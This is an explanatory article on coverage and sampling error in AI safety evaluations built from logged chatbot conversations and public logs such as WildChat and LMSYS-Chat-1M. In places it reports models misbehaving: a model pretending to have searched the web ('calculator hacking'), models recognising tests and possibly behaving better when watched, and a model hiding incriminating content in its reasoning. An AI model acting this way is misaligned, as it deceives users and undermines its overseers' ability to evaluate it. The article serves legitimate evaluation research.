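# Coverage error in AI safety evaluations built from customer conversations

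## How customer conversations become a test set, and what the resulting rate describes

Coverage error, a familiar problem in censuses and opinion polls, arises when the list from which a researcher draws a sample does not match the group the researcher wants to describe. It now matters in artificial intelligence because companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test new models on messages that customers sent to older ones. The developer takes a past conversation, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and passes that reply to a grader, usually another language model with written instructions. The failure rate is the share of replies that the grader marks as undesired, usually given per 100,000 replies.

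A traffic-derived test set is a set of prompts taken from logged conversations. It represents only the people and uses in the log. Next year's customers and their uses may be different, and the people a bad reply would hurt most may hardly appear in the log. Survey methodology offers ways to judge how much these gaps matter and to correct some of them, but every correction depends on assumptions about the people who are missing.

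### Why developers turned to their logs

Developers usually test a model's safety before release with a fixed collection of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes the industry's collections as a mix of synthetic prompts, human-written prompts, and real customer prompts that staff picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. The researchers consider these collections narrow and a deliberately skewed sample of what people ask.

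Narrowness is a problem because a prompt writer can only test for failures that somebody has thought of. In GPT-5.1, for instance, OpenAI found a behaviour it named calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Probably nobody would have written a test for that in advance. Williams and colleagues later replayed ordinary conversations with the model and found the behaviour by searching the replies automatically, so the same search before release would have caught it. This is one fairly common failure, found in retrospect, and the researchers call it limited evidence.

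The other complaint is that models can often distinguish a test from real use, and may behave better when they can. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT traffic, replayed conversations and a range of standard tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real traffic. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations. The signs of a test were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

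Those standard tests included competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, so the contrast is not purely between real prompts and handwritten safety prompts. A model that can spot a test when asked also does not necessarily act on that knowledge. The model's own written reasoning gives a more direct sign. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably in such a test in 1.20% to 26.80% of samples, against 0.018% in real traffic. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

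OpenAI adds that many of its older tests already consist of real customer prompts and so avoid the recognition problem. Recognisability is therefore a reason to use real prompts however they are picked, while the only reason to pick them at random is to get a representative rate.

### Four kinds of traffic-derived set

In a **uniform sample of logged turns**, every eligible user message in the log has the same chance of selection. Williams and colleagues delete everything after the sampled message, leaving the prefix. The new model writes the next reply, and the grader labels only that reply. OpenAI calls this method "deployment simulation" and uses it to forecast an unreleased model's failure rates. The researchers applied it to four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of failure. OpenAI reports a median forecast error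 of a factor of 1.5.

**Prompts on which an earlier model failed.** OpenAI calls its sets of these prompts Challenging Prompts or Production Benchmarks. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 in real traffic, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would most likely contain none. A set of old failures concentrates the difficult cases, so evaluators can check whether a new model still gets them wrong. But the score doesn't measure how often unsafe replies occur in real traffic, and no fixed factor converts it into that rate. Williams and colleagues give both measurements for GPT-5.4, and the last column below divides one by the other.

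| Category | Failures per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT traffic | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | about 60 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | about 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | about 150 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | about 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | none |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | about 350 |

Even the order of the categories differs between real traffic and the selected prompts. In real traffic, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence, but on the selected prompts violence scored two and a half times worse than sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had apparently stopped failing on the old cases in the set but still failed elsewhere at a rate of 11.4 per 100,000.

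**Conversations flagged by complaints.** Some failures are discovered only because a customer complains. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader approach, in which language models at OpenAI search past conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, then judge whether ChatGPT caused it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the code removed entire rows. Nobody could have recognised the mistake from the request and reply alone; it became visible when the user ran the code and complained.

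However, selecting conversations by complaint can miss failures that please the user. In another of Sheahan's cases, a user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search caught it because the messages themselves expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The search would have missed a scammer's cheerful messages, and the victim was not in the conversation to complain.

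Outside researchers cannot see a company's logs, so they use public collections such as WildChat. Its creators gave free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 to people who explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations and got forecasts that were informative but weaker than those from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The prompts are real, but they come from people who wanted free access, did not mind publication, and were using models that are now several generations old.

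Martinez (2026) argues in *Measuring GEO Visibility* that a prompt is not necessarily representative just because it came from a person. The paper covers how often AI search engines mention a given brand, but the measurement problem is the same. Martinez distinguishes a usage estimate, which targets frequencies in a defined population, period and interface, from a benchmark with fixed cases and from a panel whose weights express priorities. A benchmark has a different purpose from a usage estimate, so presenting its score as a frequency is misleading. Of the four kinds of set, only the uniform sample is designed to estimate usage, and only for the log it is drawn from.

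### The survey terms, from a telephone poll to a chat log

Suppose a newspaper wants to know what share of a town's 10,000 registered voters support a new tax. It picks 1,000 numbers at random from the telephone directory and calls them. The 10,000 voters are the target population, the group the result is meant to describe. The directory is the sampling frame, the list the newspaper draws from.

The telephone directory does not match the list of registered voters. If 2,000 voters have no listed number, they cannot enter the sample however many calls the newspaper makes. This is undercoverage. The directory also has overcoverage, because it contains people who are not registered to vote and lists some voters twice, which doubles their chance of a call. Self-selection occurs when people's own choices affect whether they end up in the data, such as when one voter asks for an unlisted number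 and another hangs up on the interviewer. Sampling error comes from chance alone. A different random sample of 1,000 numbers would give a slightly different answer, typically by about one and a half percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

Calling more people reduces sampling error but not the error from undercoverage. If 50% of the 8,000 listed voters support the tax but only 30% of the 2,000 unlisted ones do, true support is 46%. A newspaper that reached every listed voter would have no sampling error but would still report 50%. The four-point error equals the unlisted share of the population (20%) multiplied by the difference in support between listed and unlisted voters (20 points). Undercoverage therefore causes no error if both groups support the tax at the same rate, and little error if very few voters are unlisted.

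For a test set built from customer conversations, the target population is the replies that the new model will write in a given product over a given period. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set this period as 7 to 21 days after launch. The sampling frame is the part of an earlier model's log that the developer is allowed to use. Theirs was ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with several kinds of traffic removed.

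Undercoverage includes customers who have switched off data sharing and those who sign up a week after launch, since neither can appear in the sample. Overcoverage includes customers who have since left, last term's exam questions, and, if the aim is to count people, anyone with three accounts. Self-selection occurs when people decide whether to try the product, whether to allow the use of their data, and whether to keep using the product. The last decision is a particular problem for safety measurement because a person who gives up after one bad reply leaves one message in the log, while a satisfied person may leave hundreds.

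Sampling error remains even in large samples because the failures are so rare. Williams and colleagues drew about 200,000 conversations from the GPT-5.2 deployment and found unsafe self-harm replies at a rate of 5.0 per 100,000. With one graded reply per conversation, that is about ten unsafe replies, and a count of ten typically varies by about three between random samples.

Comparing a chat log to a telephone poll makes the log look better than it is in one respect. Most people listed in a telephone directory still live in the town when the newspaper calls. A chat log contains only past conversations, but the evaluation is meant to describe future ones, so some mismatch is certain even if no one opts out.

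### Grading error is a separate problem

Grading errors can also make a failure rate wrong. Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 replies and the sample is perfect. The grader catches nine in ten failures, but wrongly marks two in every 10,000 acceptable replies as failures. In 100,000 replies, it will report 9 real failures and about 20 false ones, so the measured rate is about 29 per 100,000, nearly triple the true rate. This error would remain even if the sample included the customers missing from the log, and improving the grader would not correct for their absence.

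Scoring errors and coverage errors need different checks. Having a second grader score the same saved replies changes only the scoring, while having the same grader score a different sample of conversations changes only the coverage. Martinez recommends crossing graders with samples for the same reason.

Comparing a forecast with what happens after release can miss errors that affect both. Williams and colleagues graded the replayed and the real conversations with the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, under the same instructions. This is the right way to test a forecast, but a consistent grading mistake appears on both sides and largely cancels, so a good match is no evidence that the grader is accurate. The comparison also cannot reveal errors caused by leaving out the customers whom the data rules exclude, because they are missing from both the forecast and the check.

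For some categories, the grader depends on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues count a "fabricated fact" only where the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it is false. A model that stopped writing such admissions would score better without becoming more honest. This is a current concern because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes GPT-6 Astra as less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

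### A rate needs a population, a period and a unit

A hypothetical product has ten users. Nine are light users who send one message each, and the model fails them 10% of the time. The tenth is a heavy user who sends 91 messages, and the model fails this user 1% of the time. Perhaps the heavy user has learned how to phrase requests, or asks for easier things.

The nine light users' 9 messages account for 0.9 expected failures and the heavy user's 91 messages account for 0.91, so the failure rate per message is 1.81%. Averaging the ten users' individual rates, nine of 10% and one of 1%, gives 9.1%, which is about five times as high even though the model and the people are the same. A uniform sample of messages gives 1.81% because, on average, 91 of every 100 messages it draws come from the heavy user.

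A third figure is the share of users who encounter at least one failure. If failures are independent, the heavy user has about a 60% chance of at least one in 91 messages, and the average chance across all ten users is about 15%. The developer can use the rate per message to estimate how many bad replies it will send, while the rate per user is closer to what a typical customer can expect. The 15% figure is more useful to someone worried about harm that a single reply can do.

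The choice of unit can also decide which of two models looks safer. A second model that fails light users 5% of the time and the heavy user 2% of the time would be worse than the first per message (2.27% against 1.81%) but much better per user (4.7% against 9.1%). Such a reversal is possible only when each model does better with a different group, as Martinez shows with a similar invented example. A model that is better for every user has the lower failure rate however the users are weighted.

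A developer could obtain the rate per user by drawing users first and then one message from each, or by weighting each message by one divided by the number of messages its sender wrote. Both methods need a record of who sent what. Williams and colleagues stripped account identifiers from the conversations before using them, which protects privacy but rules out calculating a rate per user unless someone attaches each sender's message count beforehand. Cleaning the data can also change the unit unintentionally. Martinez points out that removing duplicate prompts turns a sample of events into a sample of types, so a question that a thousand people asked counts as much as a question that one person asked.

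A failure rate depends on the period it covers. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates and found that the median variation within a single model's life was greater than the median change from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during those weeks, rather than from users. Still, a rate reported without dates could mislead by as much as the typical change between models.

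The population and the conditions under which the model ran need the same care. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tests the model on its Production Benchmarks without the product's additional safeguards, so those results describe the model alone. But it tests replies to users under 18 with the protections for minors switched on, so those results are closer to what a teenager would encounter.

A complete statement of a rate is therefore long. For the self-harm figure given earlier, it would be roughly "3.7 per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4 Thinking, in ChatGPT conversations of users who share their data, between 12 and 26 March 2026, as marked by a GPT-5 Thinking grader." If a report omits any part of this, readers will guess at what is missing, and will most likely assume that the number covers everyone.

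### Who uses these sets in late 2026

OpenAI has published the most specific accounts of this practice. In December 2025, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described evaluations built from production traffic in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a post on the company's alignment blog. The 2026 study used refined versions of that post's categories of misaligned behaviour. By June 2026, OpenAI reported that deployment simulation had informed some of its release decisions and that it expected to use the method more as it became easier to run.

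The company's system cards nevertheless rely heavily on selected cases. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the Production Benchmarks consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." The tests for users under 18 also come from some of the hardest real examples and carry a similar warning. For hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), OpenAI reports separately on cases that users flagged. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers the October model GPT-6.1 Terra, uses both the challenging prompts and the user-flagged cases again.

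The Astra card includes a deployment simulation that uses more than 54,000 tasks OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. In this simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about coding work inside an AI company, but employees there are not much like the public, so a rate measured on their tasks cannot substitute for one measured on ordinary conversations.

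Williams and colleagues say only that other developers commonly include hard cases from real traffic in their safety tests. They urge other laboratories to measure how well public logs such as WildChat predict their own models' failures, because WildChat contains only conversations with ChatGPT and may predict failures better for OpenAI's models than for others.

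## Which users and conversations are missing from the logs

Developers remove many conversations from their logs before sampling them. They exclude some because of users' privacy settings, others because of terms for business customers, and a few because of software limitations. Williams and colleagues list their exclusions and say that their failure rates best represent "this filtered slice" of ChatGPT traffic. The year before, OpenAI researchers had published a different list in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). That study also sampled ChatGPT conversations, but it measured use rather than failures, sorting about 1.1 million conversations by topic and purpose.

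| Traffic | Williams and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of training | Excluded | Excluded |
| Temporary Chats | Excluded | Not listed |
| Enterprise plans | Excluded | Excluded, with Business and Education plans |
| API and Codex | Excluded | Outside the study, which covers consumer plans |
| OpenAI employees | Excluded | Not listed |
| Conversations with file attachments | Excluded | Not listed |
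| Users who give their age as under 18 | Not listed | Excluded |
| Logged-out users | Not listed | Excluded |
| Deleted conversations | Not listed | Excluded |
| Deactivated or banned accounts | Not listed | Excluded |

Traffic that isn't listed as excluded may still be missing from the sample. For instance, a deleted conversation may have been removed from the log before anyone sampled from it.

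### Whom each exclusion removes

OpenAI may train on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user switches off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. To opt out, a person has to know that the setting exists and care enough to find it. Excluding those who opt out therefore probably removes people who know more than most about privacy, along with people who have something particular to protect, such as a therapist writing up notes or somebody in the middle of a divorce. The setting affects only new conversations, so a user's earlier messages could stay in the sampling frame unless the researchers drop the whole account, as Chatterji and colleagues did for at least part of their data.

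Temporary Chats remove conversations from the log rather than people. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that these chats do not appear in the user's history and that OpenAI does not train on them. Someone might ask about recipes and spreadsheets in ordinary chats but open a Temporary Chat to ask about a sexually transmitted infection. That person would still appear in the log, with the right age and country, but the sensitive question would be missing. Comparing the log's users with the customer base would not reveal this gap.

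Deleted conversations probably follow the same pattern. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to do so. The options to delete a conversation or an account raised willingness most. Participants were rating imagined situations, so the results don't show what people actually delete. But they suggest that people value deletion when they write about anxiety, depression or trouble in a relationship, and people probably delete those conversations more often than conversations about recipes.

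Leaving out Enterprise customers removes much of the use inside large organisations. Leaving out the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, removes a more varied group. These users may be talking to a companion app, a shop's customer service bot or a tutoring program, and may not know that an OpenAI model writes the replies. Leaving out Codex removes programming sessions in which the model can change the user's files.

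Missing users are undercoverage only if they belong to the target population, which depends on the claim. Leaving API customers out of the log causes no error if a developer reports a failure rate for consumer ChatGPT, but it is undercoverage if the developer reports how often "the model" gives unsafe replies. Removing OpenAI's own employees most likely improves the frame, since staff try out the product in ways that customers do not.

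Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attachments because their software could not process them. This unintentionally removed certain uses, since people attach blood test results, tenancy agreements, photographs of homework and spreadsheets of accounts. If a model misreads a table in a medical report, a test set of typed messages will not reveal that failure.

Chatterji and colleagues' study filters users by the age they report. This removes teenagers who gave their real age but keeps those who claimed to be adults. The sample therefore includes some teenagers, but a rate calculated from it can't be used to estimate how the model treats teenagers.

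Chatterji and colleagues excluded logged-out users, who use ChatGPT without an account. Their data on logged-out messages began only in March 2025, almost a year after OpenAI first allowed people to use ChatGPT this way. They describe logged-out users as a minority but give no figure. This group probably includes many first-time and occasional users, and some people who avoid accounts on purpose.

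Excluding banned accounts matters most for the disallowed-content categories. A user whom OpenAI banned for repeatedly asking for forbidden material gave the model many chances to fail, and removing the account removes those conversations from the evaluation. But the ban does not shrink the target population as much, because new users with the same aims will arrive after the next release. Deactivated accounts may include people who stopped using the product after a bad experience.

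Some users appear in the logs but change what they write. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly, and half said they remove sensitive details from their messages. This causes no coverage error if they keep doing it with the next model, because the logs then match what that model will receive.

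### How many people opt out

There appear to be no published figures for the share of ChatGPT users who opt out of training or the share of messages they send, only indirect evidence.

Most of the weekly users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know that companies can train models on their conversations, or that users can opt out. People rarely change a setting they don't know about, so the opt-out rate among these weekly users was most likely well under half. The survey covered several chatbots in June and July 2024, and awareness may have risen since.

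The people Kwesi and colleagues surveyed had trouble understanding how a training opt-out works, and they often doubted that privacy controls would do what companies promise. This confusion and doubt probably keep some people who know about the opt-out from using it.

The design of the opt-out screen seems to have a large effect on whether users opt out. In a small interview study of students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a privacy panel offered the choice during chatbot use. Four students opted out and five kept the default, which was to share. One of the five first said "I would opt out of this", then read the description, whose wording was consistent with ChatGPT's own, and decided to keep sharing. Another kept sharing because the panel had already helped to remove the important details. Nine students are too few to establish a rate,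 but the contrast with the UK survey suggests that a rate measured under one screen design would not hold under another, so an opt-out rate can jump between two model releases because a company redesigned a menu.

OpenAI could publish the number of messages sent by opted-out accounts, since counting them doesn't require reading them. Chatterji and colleagues already report exact totals for all consumer plans, 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, and those totals include users whose messages they could not classify.

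### The undercoverage formula

The telephone poll in the previous section had an error equal to the unlisted share of voters multiplied by the difference in opinion. The same rule holds for failure rates:

bias = (share not covered) × (covered rate − uncovered rate)

If a share *u* of replies is missing from the log, and the failure rate is *c* inside the log and *n* outside it, then the true rate across all replies is the weighted average (1 − *u*)*c* + *un*. An estimate based only on the log is *c*, so its error is *c* minus the true rate, or *u*(*c* − *n*).

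Suppose the log misses 10% of replies, and the model fails 10 times per 100,000 logged replies and 40 times per 100,000 unlogged ones. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 per 100,000, which is 30% higher than the 10 per 100,000 a developer would estimate from the log. The formula gives the same underestimate, 0.1 × (10 − 40) = −3 per 100,000.

The missing share, *u*, has to be in the same unit as the rate. For a rate per reply, *u* is the share of replies missing from the log, which may differ greatly from the share of users missing. If 5% of users opt out and each receives twice as many replies as other users, they account for about 9.5% of replies.

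When several groups are missing, each contributes an error equal to its share of all conversations multiplied by its difference from the logged conversations, and these errors can cancel. Office workers on Enterprise plans may well trigger fewer unsafe replies about self-harm than the average user, while people in Temporary Chats trigger more. The total error could then be small even though both groups' errors are large, and it could become large if the company changed only one of the rules that exclude these groups.

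When failures are rare, missing replies can make the log understate the true failure rate by far more than they can make it overstate it. In the example, if the missing 10% of replies contained no failures, the true rate would be 9 per 100,000, slightly below the reported 10. If every missing reply were a failure, the true rate would be 10,009 per 100,000. Nobody believes that extreme, but the log can't rule it out, and the plausible values in between cover a wide range. For the true rate to be double the reported one, the missing replies would have to fail at 110 per 100,000, eleven times as often as the rest. That seems high for opted-out users as a whole, who mostly ask ordinary things, but it is plausible for a category such as self-harm if people move those conversations in particular into Temporary Chats.

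### Why the log cannot supply the missing rate

A developer can calculate the first factor in the formula by counting the replies that fall outside its log. The second factor requires the failure rate among replies that no grader has scored. The developer cannot get that rate from a larger sample of the log or from a check after release, because both leave out the same conversations.

If the failure rate in the log is the same for young and old users, for paying and free users, and for people who write a lot and a little, it is somewhat more believable that opted-out users are no different. But that inference assumes that the reasons people are missing from the log are unrelated to what makes the model fail. The two are probably connected in the most worrying exclusions, such as Temporary Chats, which people open because of what they are about to ask.

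The earlier messages of people who later opted out can fill only part of this gap. The setting affects only new conversations, so these messages remain available and would show how the model treated those people before they opted out. But if someone opts out because they are about to start discussing an illness, the earlier messages won't include that discussion, which is the part that matters. Using them would also be hard to reconcile with the user's evident wishes.

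In practice researchers assume that the second factor is zero, often without saying so. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of consumer messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, and multiply this out to 1,911 million such messages a day. This applies a percentage measured on sampled users to a total that covers all users, which is right only if opted-out, under-age and logged-out users send the same proportion of non-work messages as the rest. A moderate difference would hardly change a share as large as 73%, but a failure rate of 5 per 100,000 could double if a modest number of failures were concentrated in the missing tenth.

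### WildChat: free access in exchange for consent

The public logs that outside researchers use have no opted-out users, since everyone in them agreed to publication. But they leave a much larger gap than opt-outs do, because almost none of the people who will use a company's next model have conversations in them. The share not covered in the formula is then close to 100%, so the error is roughly the difference between the failure rate on the public log and the failure rate among real customers. The smaller that difference, the more useful the public log. Williams and colleagues could measure it because they had both kinds of data, and they found WildChat usable but clearly worse than recent traffic.

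To build the *WildChat* collection, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the researchers paid for visitors to use them. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish what they wrote. The chatbots collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

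The way WildChat's chatbots were offered affected who used them. Zhao and colleagues think that most users had some connection to the IT world, because of where the chatbots were hosted, and that links on Reddit brought in particular communities. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, against 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Nearly nine in ten of the messages counted as toxic were sexual. A small number of users can account for many such messages. One widely copied prompt for extracting erotica appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

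Free access also drew users from places where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. Three of these, Russia, China and Hong Kong, accounted for 30% of the traffic.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They grouped about 12,000 Copilot users from 2024 by the number of days on which they used it: 1 to 10 (low activity), 11 to 25, and 26 or more (high activity). A language model labelled each conversation by subject. The table gives the average share of some subjects in each group.

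| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Even people who used WildChat on only a few days had interests more like those of high-activity Copilot users than those of low-activity users. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between WildChat and low-activity Copilot users was 0.28 for subjects and 0.34 for the purpose of the conversation, compared with 0.19 and 0.26 between WildChat and high-activity users. WildChat is still not very close to the high-activity users, and its shares of creative writing and programming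 are well beyond theirs.

Bing Copilot is an imperfect comparison for WildChat because it belongs to a search engine, and people used it more for simple factual questions. Over the periods studied, these fell from 62% to 49% of tasks on Copilot and from 32% to 17% on WildChat. The Copilot data also come only from the English-language interface. Data from ChatGPT itself give some support to the finding on programming, since Chatterji and colleagues put programming at 4.2% of messages there. But the exact WildChat shares depend heavily on the labelling method. Zhao and colleagues ran their own classifier on a sample of English conversations and found that 6.7% were coding and 61.9% fell into a broad category of assisted and creative writing.

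*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. This finding seems solid. Heavy users dominated these conversations, and one of them asked for versions of the same time-travel story about a news editor in more than 30 conversations. A uniform sample of WildChat treats each of those conversations as a separate case.

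WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, running to July 2025. Some of these are not real conversations, because programmers evidently used the free chatbots instead of paying for the API. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for templates, which they defined as the same first 500 characters appearing in at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations make up 39% of the public release. The ten most common templates account for over 15%, and the largest, with 200,698 conversations, is for setting up a bot with a playful persona for a gaming group's chat. Others are for extracting names from financial text or checking whether a passage is a job advert.

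Nine of the ten largest templates surged after September 2024, so an evaluator can avoid most of them by using only earlier conversations. The other, which turns ideas into prompts for the image generator Midjourney, was present before then. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as a distinct cluster in a map of the first million conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson used only data from before September 2024 in their comparison with Copilot, so the later surge does not explain their result.

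### Short conversations

WildChat conversations are also shorter than those in ChatGPT histories donated by users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and donate them, using the right under European data protection law to a copy of the data a company holds on you. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply, compared with 1.7 for the 4.8 million WildChat conversations.

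That comparison exaggerates the gap, because donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 WildChat users met the same conditions. Karnam and colleagues sampled 300 of them at random, and those users' conversations averaged 2.6 turns. The donated conversations were about 2.3 times as long as those of comparably active WildChat users, rather than 3.5 times.

Even the closer comparison has a weakness, because an internet address with hundreds of WildChat conversations may belong to a script or a shared network rather than to one person. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded any address with more than 161 conversations for this reason, but the 300 WildChat users averaged 418 each. Scripts usually send one message and stop, which would lower the average number of turns per conversation. The first WildChat release, from before the surge in scripts, averaged 2.5 turns across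 all users.

The donors aren't a representative sample of ChatGPT's users either. They were 61% male, 44% were between 25 and 34, and all were willing to give a stranger their chat history for a few dollars. Temporary Chats never enter a user's history, so they are presumably also missing from the donations. But people who have opted out of training can still donate conversations, so donations can include some people whom the company's own test sets leave out.

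Conversation length affects which failures a test can reveal. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that 63% of a sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations contained a single user message. A test built from one of these conversations gives the model only that message. WildChat therefore offers few opportunities to observe failures that appear only after a long exchange, such as a model gradually coming to agree with whatever the user believes.

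Researchers often then remove more conversations from the logs. Potts and Sudhof removed those labelled adversarial or explicit before sampling, which suited their question about ordinary failures. A safety evaluator who reused their sample would miss most of the conversations likely to contain disallowed content. Potts and Sudhof also point to a newer public collection, ShareChat, which runs to October 2025.

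### LMSYS-Chat-1M: people who came to test models

The other large public log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has a more specific skew. It contains a million conversations that the researchers collected from their own website between April and August 2023. The site was free and required no registration, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use. They could talk to one model, compare two models of their choice, or enter Chatbot Arena, where they picked the better of two anonymous models' replies to the same message. The site offered 25 models, but almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of its default model.

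Zheng and colleagues state that most LMSYS-Chat-1M users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Coding and software were the main subjects in a sample of 100,000 English conversations. Two of the 20 topic clusters contained many near-identical messages that scripts had probably submitted in batches. Deng and colleagues found a different mix of topics in WildChat, with more creative writing and without the cluster of chemistry questions they found in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

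People testing a model behave differently from people who want its help. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) treats the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which users put adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. A customer with a real problem is more likely to reach a sensitive subject gradually. Correcting for such differences would require knowing which user wrote each conversation. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) decided against using LMSYS-Chat-1M in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, their study of individual users, partly because it has so little of this information.

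What people asked also depended on which model they were using. Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged something the user wrote. The share was 3.2% for Vicuna-13B, 5.0% for GPT-4, and 22.8% for Vicuna-33B, a larger version of the default model. Most of the flagged Vicuna-33B conversations were sexual. Repeated or scripted prompts may explain part of this, since the count includes duplicates. Users may also have heard that this model would comply. A test set drawn from the Vicuna-33B conversations would contain about seven times as much flagged material as one drawn from the Vicuna-13B conversations, even though both came from the same website in the same year.

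## Why a very large log does not cure self-selection

A very large log can still give a badly wrong failure rate if people's own choices decide which conversations it contains. A developer who cannot measure the failure rate among the missing conversations therefore cannot assume that the log's size makes it unimportant. This applies even to ChatGPT, which handles billions of messages a day, far more than any opinion poll collects. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an equation that shows how little size protects against this error.

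### Deriving Meng's identity

Suppose a model has ten conversations and fails in two of them. The log holds five of the ten, including both failures. The true failure rate is 20%, but the rate in the log is 40%, an error of 20 percentage points.

To turn this into a formula, give each conversation two numbers. G is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it did not. R is 1 if the conversation is in the log and 0 if it is not. Averaged over all ten conversations, G gives the true failure rate, 0.2, and R gives the fraction recorded, *f*, which is 0.5. The product R × G equals 1 only for a failure that is in the log, so its average is also 0.2. Dividing that average by *f* gives the failure rate in the log, 0.4. The error is therefore

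error = average of (R × G) / *f* − average of G

which is the same as

error = [average of (R × G) − *f* × average of G] / *f*

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. Here it is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and dividing by 0.5 gives the error of 0.2. If the log held the same share of the failures as of the other conversations, the covariance and the error would both be zero.

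A correlation, ρ, is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of both quantities. The standard deviation of R is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G, the covariance equals ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ. Dividing by *f* gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

In the example, ρ is 0.5, the square root is 1 and σ is 0.4, and their product is again 0.2. The identity holds however the conversations got into the log. It assumes that every G is correct, so it doesn't account for grading mistakes.

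Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if failures are more likely than other conversations to be in the data, and negative if they are less likely. In a random sample it differs from zero only by chance, typically by about one divided by the square root of the population size, or about 0.00003 for a population of a billion conversations.

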